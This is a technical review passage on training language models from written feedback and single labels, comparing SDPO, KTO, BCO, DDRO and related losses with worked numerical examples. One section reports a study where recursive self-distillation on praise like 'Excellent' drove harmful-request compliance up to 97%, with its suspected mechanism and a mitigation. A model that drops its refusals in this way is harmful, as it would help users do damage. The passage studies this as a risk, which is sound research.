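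SDPO also departs from the identity, because each answer receives its own comment and therefore its own teacher. If the teachers for A, B and C gave those answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum would be 1.2 rather than 1. Each teacher still provides a proper distribution to match at each token, but the targets from different comments can conflict.

The target also changes during training, since teacher and student share their weights. When Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher the student's current weights throughout training, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 50.6% with a teacher held close to its starting weights, and 48.8% with a frozen one.

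### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, state the premise of self-distillation formally: the model with feedback earns at least as high an average reward as the model without it. They then prove that SDPO's reverse KL can lower the student's reward even when this is true. An idealised small step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by a small power of the density ratio and rescales. With a power of 0.1, a case with three answers works out as follows:

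| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.150 |
| mediocre | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.577 |
| bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.273 |
| average reward | | 0.450 | 0.555 | 0.438 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the step mainly lowers that answer's probability. More of that probability goes to the bad answer than to the excellent one. Further steps towards a fixed teacher would eventually improve the model's answers, but in self-distillation the teacher may have changed by then.

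Agrawal and colleagues replace reverse KL with forward cross-entropy, which averages −log π over the teacher's answers. For a small step of size η, the change in average reward is

reverse KL: η · Cov(reward, log of the ratio)

forward cross-entropy: η · Cov(reward, ratio) = η · (teacher's average reward − student's average reward)

where the covariances are over the student's answers. The second line is positive whenever the teacher is better. In the example, a step with η = 0.1 raises the average reward to 0.466. Their method generally beat SDPO on four scientific subjects, though it also credits early tokens for later agreement with the teacher, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues also got their best results with forward KL, although their derivation uses reverse KL.

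### Follow-up messages and edits

Chat users often comment on answers without being asked. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's next message as the feedback f. If a user writes "I said YES or NO only", SDPO lowers the probability of the extra words in the previous answer. They trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. Other researchers had selected most of these conversations because users corrected or complained about an answer. Each table cell gives the score before and after training.

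| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | IFEval (%) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, but the gains did not come from copying them, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same answers halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. When the next message changed the subject, the log-ratios were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from such messages.

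Earlier results were less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used a strong model to rewrite weak answers to address users' complaints. Training on this feedback improved MT-Bench scores but not scores on a harder test, and the rewrites were not reliably better than answers the strong model wrote from scratch.

Users of writing and coding assistants often fix the draft themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives three losses from a draft y and its edited version y′. The first imitates y′, the second applies DPO with y′ preferred to y, and the third trains a model to predict the amount of editing and uses that prediction as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Imitation copies any faults the user left in. DPO avoids that but gets no training signal from a draft the user accepted unchanged, because y and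 y′ are then identical. The paper also trains several policies and uses a selection rule to favour those whose drafts need the least editing. In tests with simulated users, this worked better than relying on any single loss.

### Weak models and unhelpful comments

Small models could once hardly use written feedback. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues asked models to delete specified words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%. Smaller models can now use feedback, but they still benefit less than large ones. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grows with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Combining SDPO with GRPO's reward helped the smallest Qwen3 model, presumably because that model interpreted the feedback unreliably.

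In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), by contrast, comments helped the smaller model more because it found fewer faults on its own. On synthetic examples, they raised the share of successful revisions from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large one. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models kept repeating some errors even when the comments came from a model with nearly complete access to the correct answers.

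Vague comments are a particular problem for self-distillation. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that raw failure messages made training worse when successes were rare, because they don't identify the decision that caused the failure. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that training with criticism matched to the steps of the answer beat GRPO by 16.1 points and training with a teacher that had a reference solution by 5.3. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the model's answer, so the teacher also lowers the probability of correct steps.

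A better teacher does not guarantee that the student learns. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026), the model often searched better with feedback in its prompt, but training did not reliably preserve the gain. The student fell back on search routines that hardly depended on the question. Conversely, in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026), students trained only on answers with noisy teacher signals improved about as fast as students trained on all the answers. Higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the model learned the content of the feedback.

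There is less evidence about comments that are wrong. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones too. Self-distillation has no safeguard against this, because its reward measures how much a comment changes the model's probabilities, whether or not the comment is right.

Training on praise can make a model less safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. They repeatedly trained each model to respond without any comment in its prompt the way it responded when the prompt included the word "Excellent". Compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. Compliance rose less, to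 between 47% and 57%, when they trained on the student's own answers, as SDPO does. Praise for the refusals from a simulated user raised Qwen's compliance to as much as 64%. The comment "I like Owls" also made both models less safe, but "Do not help with my request" did not. The increase was greater in larger models, which respond more strongly to what is in their prompts.

These figures are close to a worst case, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the most harmful stage of training at which the model still wrote coherent text. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect. But "Excellent" had not made the original models more compliant, so checking a comment's immediate effect would not have revealed the danger. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the comment slightly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals usually begin, and that each round amplifies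 the change. Freezing the teacher would prevent this amplification, and in Hübotter and colleagues' programming runs it lowered accuracy by less than two points.

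## What these losses still assume about preferences

A loss that never compares two answers still makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so it ranks them. To find the ranking, take the loss's best policy π and define

r(x,y) = β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

With this reward, π is exactly the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and the normalising constant is one. Every loss therefore has an implied reward, regardless of how the loss was derived.

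For imitation with β = 1, the implied reward is log(π_data/π_ref), so an answer counts as better if demonstrators write it more often than the model does. In the earlier example, demonstrators gave answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gave them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so A had the highest reward. Another model might already give them with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The rewards implied by the same demonstrations are then −0.29, 0.69 and 0.69, and A comes last. Both models should end up with the demonstrators' distribution. The implied reward describes how a particular model has to change, and is weak evidence of how good an answer is.

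Good and bad labels are difficult to interpret because different losses turn the same labels into different rewards. The implied reward is easier to identify for the other signals. In DRO it is the numerical score, up to a constant for each prompt, and in QRPO it is the score's rank. A feedback-conditional policy ranks answers by how likely they are to earn the comment in its prompt.

### Three policies from the same labels

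Suppose the reference model writes the answers, and let q be an answer's approval rate. Good answers then have the distribution

p₊(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · q(x,y) / (average approval rate for the prompt).

Under their mixture assumption, DDRO and RDRO have the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning on the good answers, which is p₊, the distribution of those answers. This optimum is the reference distribution multiplied by q and rescaled, so the implied reward at β = 1 is log q.

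BCO trains a logistic classifier with the score s = β · log-ratio − δ. An answer with approval rate q contributes

−q · log σ(s) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(s)),

and setting the derivative to zero gives σ(s) = q. The best score is therefore log[q/(1 − q)], the logarithm of the odds of approval. If the shift δ makes the probabilities sum to one, the policy is proportional to π_ref · [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β).

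For KTO, write u for β · (log-ratio − z₀) and hold the reference point z₀ fixed. As Ethayarajh and colleagues show in their proof about contradictory raters, the loss is then a straight line in σ(u):

q · λ_D + [(1 − q) · λ_U − q · λ_D] · σ(u)

Because the loss is a straight line, it has no minimum in the middle. It keeps falling as the answer becomes more likely if q is above λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), and as the answer becomes less likely if q is below that threshold. With equal weights, the threshold is 50%.

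Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, equally often. Raters approve of A 90% of the time and of B 60% of the time.

| Loss | What it takes from the approval rate | Policy, A : B |
|---|---|---|
| DDRO, RDRO | q, here 0.9 and 0.6 | 60 : 40 |
| BCO, β = 1 | q/(1 − q), here 9 and 1.5 | 86 : 14 |
| KTO, equal weights | whether q exceeds 50% | both up, no ordering between them |

The results in the last two rows depend on the threshold and on β. BCO's own threshold gives about 85:15. Lowering β has a much larger effect. At β = 0.1, with a suitable shift, the odds ratio rises from 6 to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

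KTO's loss sets no target for either answer, but two answers that share all the probability can't both become more likely. At the start of training, the expected push on A is four times as strong as the push on B, because A's approval rate is 40 points above the threshold and B's is 10 points above it. With z₀ = 0 and β = 0.1, the best valid policy is about 80 : 20. KTO therefore favors A, but only because the answers compete for probability.

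KTO's weights can even reverse the direction in which training changes B's probability. In this example 75% of the labels are good, so weights in the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend put the threshold between 67% and 75%. B's share of good labels falls below that threshold, so training makes B less likely although most raters like it. With balanced weights, KTO in effect compares each answer's share of good labels with the dataset's average.

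The labels alone do not determine which of these policies is right. That also depends on whether the developer wants the best answer every time, which is a reason to reject 60 to 40, or variety, which is a reason to reject 60 million to one. Wang, Li and Liu (2025) make a similar point in *PIPA*, which treats alignment as a maximum-likelihood problem and obtains DPO and KTO from it by imposing different prior constraints. Their own two choices of constraint raised scores on mathematics tests by 3% to 10%.

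### Preferences that go in a circle

Higuchi and Suzuki present DDRO as a method that assumes no model of human preference. Their main argument against the Bradley–Terry model concerns circular preferences, which can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

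Higuchi and Suzuki prove that no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce this pattern, and Takahashi and colleagues repeat the proof. Let t be the probability that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities require equal differences in reward:

r_A − r_B = r_B − r_C = r_C − r_A

These three differences add up to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Each difference must then be zero, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong unless t is 50%.

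Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss instead finds the closest fit to the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, and DPO's optimum is the reference model. If raters compare A with B eight times as often as either other pair, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. More data with the same mix of pairs would only make that ranking more certain.

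Now split the comparisons into single labels, as DDRO and RDRO allow, and suppose the reference model writes both answers in each pair. With reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the calculation is:

| Answer | Reference | Share of its comparisons won | Distribution of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.187 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.550 | 0.330 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.483 |

B has the highest approval rate because raters usually prefer it to C, the most common alternative. The ratio methods therefore make B more likely and A less likely, although two thirds of raters prefer A to B. If A and C swapped reference probabilities, C would have the highest approval rate.

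A dataset of single labels also cannot record a preference cycle, so a method that trains on such data cannot misrepresent one. Single labels record only two distributions, one of good answers and one of bad, and Pukdee and colleagues' result on independent draws implies that comparisons between the two always fit a Bradley–Terry model.

A preference cycle doesn't contradict Higuchi and Suzuki's claim, because they claim that the trained policy converges to p₊, not that it reproduces the cycle. That distribution exists however raters form their preferences, and more data brings the policy closer to it if the mixture assumption holds. DPO's limit, by contrast, has a clear meaning only if the Bradley–Terry model is at least nearly true.

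Takahashi and colleagues add that using single-answer data does not by itself remove the limits of a preference model. Their example is SPIN, which shares DPO's loss and so cannot represent a cycle. RDRO's policy cannot represent one either, because any rule that gives each answer one number also ranks the answers. To represent a cycle, a method has to store a probability for each pair of answers. Some methods do this and then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that policy gives each answer a third of the time, regardless of the reference model.

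The experiments provide little evidence about cyclic preferences. Higuchi and Suzuki split a paired version of UltraFeedback into single labels, trained DDRO on them and compared it with DPO trained on the intact pairs. On LLaMA 7B, DDRO won 59.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons and DPO won 55.6%, while their GSM8K scores were within 0.1 points of each other. Removing the links between answers evidently did little harm. But the pairs came from GPT-4's numerical scores, which cannot produce cyclic preferences, so this test could not show DDRO's theoretical advantage.

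### What pairs lose and what single labels need

Comparisons lose information about absolute quality, so on their own they cannot distinguish two good answers from two poor ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this for KTO's value function, assuming the reference point stays fixed. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, subtracting 3 from both rewards doesn't change the best policy, and a rater still picks the better answer 73% of the time. But with a reference point of zero and β = 1, the answers' values fall from 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.27 and 0.12.

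They suggest this may help explain why human judges saw a larger gap between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. The theorem gives that explanation limited support, because it also shows that the lost information does not change the KL-penalised optimum. Absolute quality matters for other purposes, such as deciding whether the model should attempt a question.

Single labels contain information about absolute quality, but not every loss uses it. Suppose approval of the two answers in the earlier example fell from 90% and 60% to 9% and 6%. The distribution of good answers would still be 60 : 40, so the target of DDRO and RDRO for that prompt would not change. BCO's target would move from 86 : 14 to 61 : 39. KTO with equal weights would now lower the probability of both answers.

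A label also depends on where the rater draws the line between good and bad. Suppose a strict rater approves of answers that deserve at least 8 out of 10, and a lenient one approves of anything from 4 upwards. For the same prompt, the strict rater labels an answer worth 7 as bad, and the lenient rater labels another worth 5 as good. Both would have chosen the first answer in a comparison, but the labels favour the second.

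Assigning raters at random solves part of this problem. An answer's approval rate q is then the share of raters whose threshold lies below its quality, so better answers have higher approval rates. The size of the gaps between approval rates still depends on how the thresholds are distributed. If they follow a logistic distribution with scale 1, then q = σ(quality − average threshold), and the log-odds that BCO estimates equal the quality, apart from a constant. Suppose one randomly chosen rater then judges answer A and another judges answer B. If only one of them approves, the probability that the approved answer is A is σ(quality of A − quality of B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. BCO runs without the logistic assumption, but equal differences in its implied reward correspond to equal differences in quality only if that assumption holds.

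Researchers often decide for themselves the lowest rating that counts as good, and their choice can change which answer ranks higher. For example, one answer's ratings might be 50% 5s and 40% 4s, while another's are 10% 5s and 85% 4s. If only a 5 counts as good, as in the simulations by Jung and colleagues, the first answer leads by 50% to 10%. If a 4 also counts, the second leads by 95% to 90%.

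Developers can adjust for strict and lenient raters, but outsiders may not know whether they did. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), collectors of preference data sometimes calibrate it across labellers, and they don't always document or share how they decided. Calibration matters more for single labels than for the comparisons discussed there, because a rater's general leniency cancels out in a comparison.

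In a chat product, users also decide whether to leave a label. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models this with two estimators, one for what a user prefers and one for how likely the user is to react. Its experiments simulate such feedback on three existing datasets by making the chance of a reaction depend on the true preference.

Suppose 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users click. Without a correction, the estimated approval rates for the two answers from before would be 69% for A and 27% for B, while the true rates are 90% and 60%.

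- KTO with equal weights now pushes B down, because B has fallen below 50%.
- RDRO, with α set to the observed share of good labels, moves from 60 : 40 to about 70 : 30.
- BCO's ideal ratio stays at 86 : 14, because the difference in reaction rates divides both answers' odds by four.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers stays at 60 : 40, because satisfied users click equally often for both answers.

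BCO and fine-tuning are safe here only because the chance of a click depends on satisfaction alone. If users reacted more often to long answers, for example, fine-tuning would teach the model to write more of them.

### Raters who disagree

All these losses treat a 60% approval rate the same way, whether everyone has doubts about the answer or 60% of raters love it and the rest object to it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists as one of the field's presumptions that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences, and notes that economists disagree about whether such aggregation is possible.

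Each loss works like a voting rule when it has no way to tell raters apart. Suppose 60% of raters approve only of answer A, the other 40% approve only of answer B, and the reference model gives both equally often. A model trained with DDRO or RDRO would give A and B in proportion to their support, a ratio of 60:40. With BCO at β = 1, the ratio would be 69:31. KTO with equal weights would make A more likely and B less likely until the model almost never gave B.

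If answer B is false and 40% of raters don't notice, a policy with proportional support gives B 40% of the time, which is much worse than following the majority. The labels would look the same if raters simply preferred different answers, so the developer has to choose between a proportional loss and a majority loss based on what they know about the question.

Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a model aligned to an unrepresentative group of raters may serve everyone else less well. They also warn that users' tastes adapt to the models they use, so wide deployment could make preferences more alike. They hope cheap binary feedback will make it easier to hear from under-represented groups and to train separate models for them. Separate models would avoid the voting problem between groups, but not within them.

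### Preferences that enter through data selection

A model can also learn preferences that appear nowhere in its loss, because people have already selected its training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, use image generators such as Midjourney as an example. A user receives four images for a prompt and asks for a larger version of one. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the images that users chose to enlarge. A developer can train the next model to imitate these images without using any rejected images or a reward.

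Ferbach and colleagues assume that a user who sees K samples picks each with probability proportional to exp(reward), the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two options. They then prove that as K grows, exact imitation of the chosen samples gives

π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z.

This is the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1. After t rounds of selection and imitation, the result is the optimum at β = 1/t. For three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the process works out as follows:

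| Training data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| unselected samples | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| best of two, one round | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| best of very many, one round | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| best of very many, two rounds | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A small K limits how much each round can change the model, since no answer can become more than K times as likely. Without fresh outside data, though, repeated selection eventually leaves only the answers with the highest reward.

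GSIL's demonstrations, which GPT-4 or human raters had preferred to other answers, brought preferences into training in the same way.

Selection can also preserve disagreement. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis with two groups who want different things. For each selection, the chooser comes from the first group with probability w and from the second otherwise. If neither group likes the other's favourites, the model settles on a mixture in which the first group's favourites have a share of w, instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer.

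Falahati and colleagues interpret this mixture as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximises the product of the two groups' benefits, each raised to the power of its weight. If the first group has weight w and each group's benefit is the share of answers it likes, a for the first and 1 − a for the second, the product is a^w · (1 − a)^(1−w), which is largest at a = w. The share is less certain when each group also likes the other's favourites somewhat. If w = 0.6 and each group values the other's favourites up to a tenth as much as its own, the first group's share lies between 56% and 67%.

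The theorem leaves out answers that are neither group's favourite but acceptable to both, because it assumes that everything outside the two sets of favourites loses probability in every round. Near the final mixture, an answer breaks this assumption if its reward is less than log 2 (about 0.69) below each group's maximum. It would then gain probability and could displace both sets of favourites. People who disagree often have a tolerable second choice, so this case deserves more attention. Both theories also assume that each new model fits its data perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues tested theirs on toy data and small images, where selection by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

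### Is "preference-free" a fair name?

The best argument for the name is that DDRO and RDRO need no formula for how people choose. DPO's derivation converts rewards into choice probabilities with the logistic function, and it fails if people don't choose that way. The ratio methods need only samples labeled good and samples labeled bad. Even if raters are inconsistent, have circular preferences or are swayed by mood, p₊ is still a definite distribution that can be estimated more accurately with more data.

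*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a further reason to aim for a distribution. As the amount of data grows, the usual KL penalty should fade, because a prior model is needed less. But without the penalty, the policy that maximises the reward gives the same answer to a prompt every time. If the penalty stays, it keeps the policy away from what the data support. A target distribution avoids this dilemma because a policy that matches it is already optimal.

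The same paper also contains the best argument against the name. It learns a target distribution π* from comparisons, and to do so it has to state how the comparisons depend on the target:

probability of preferring a to b = π*(a|x)^γ / [π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ]

This is a Bradley–Terry model, which the paper concedes rules out cyclic preferences. The developer chooses the exponent γ. If A and B are the only answers and raters prefer A six times out of seven, the target gives A a probability of 86% at γ = 1 and 97% at γ = 0.5. The paper argues in its defence that existing methods make similar assumptions without stating them.

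DDRO and RDRO also assume that a model should give each answer in proportion to both how often the reference model writes it and how often raters approve of it. The labels don't support this rule over one based on the odds of approval or an approval threshold. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and raters approve of one 90% of the time and the other 60%, the weaker answer could appear 40% of the time or almost never, depending on the rule. Their mixture assumption also requires that raters approve of the same share of answers to every prompt.

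It would therefore be fair to describe DDRO and RDRO as methods that do not model comparisons. "Preference-free" is too strong, because a method that contained no preferences would have no reason to move the policy in one direction rather than another. The term is too strong even for plain fine-tuning once people have selected the demonstrations.
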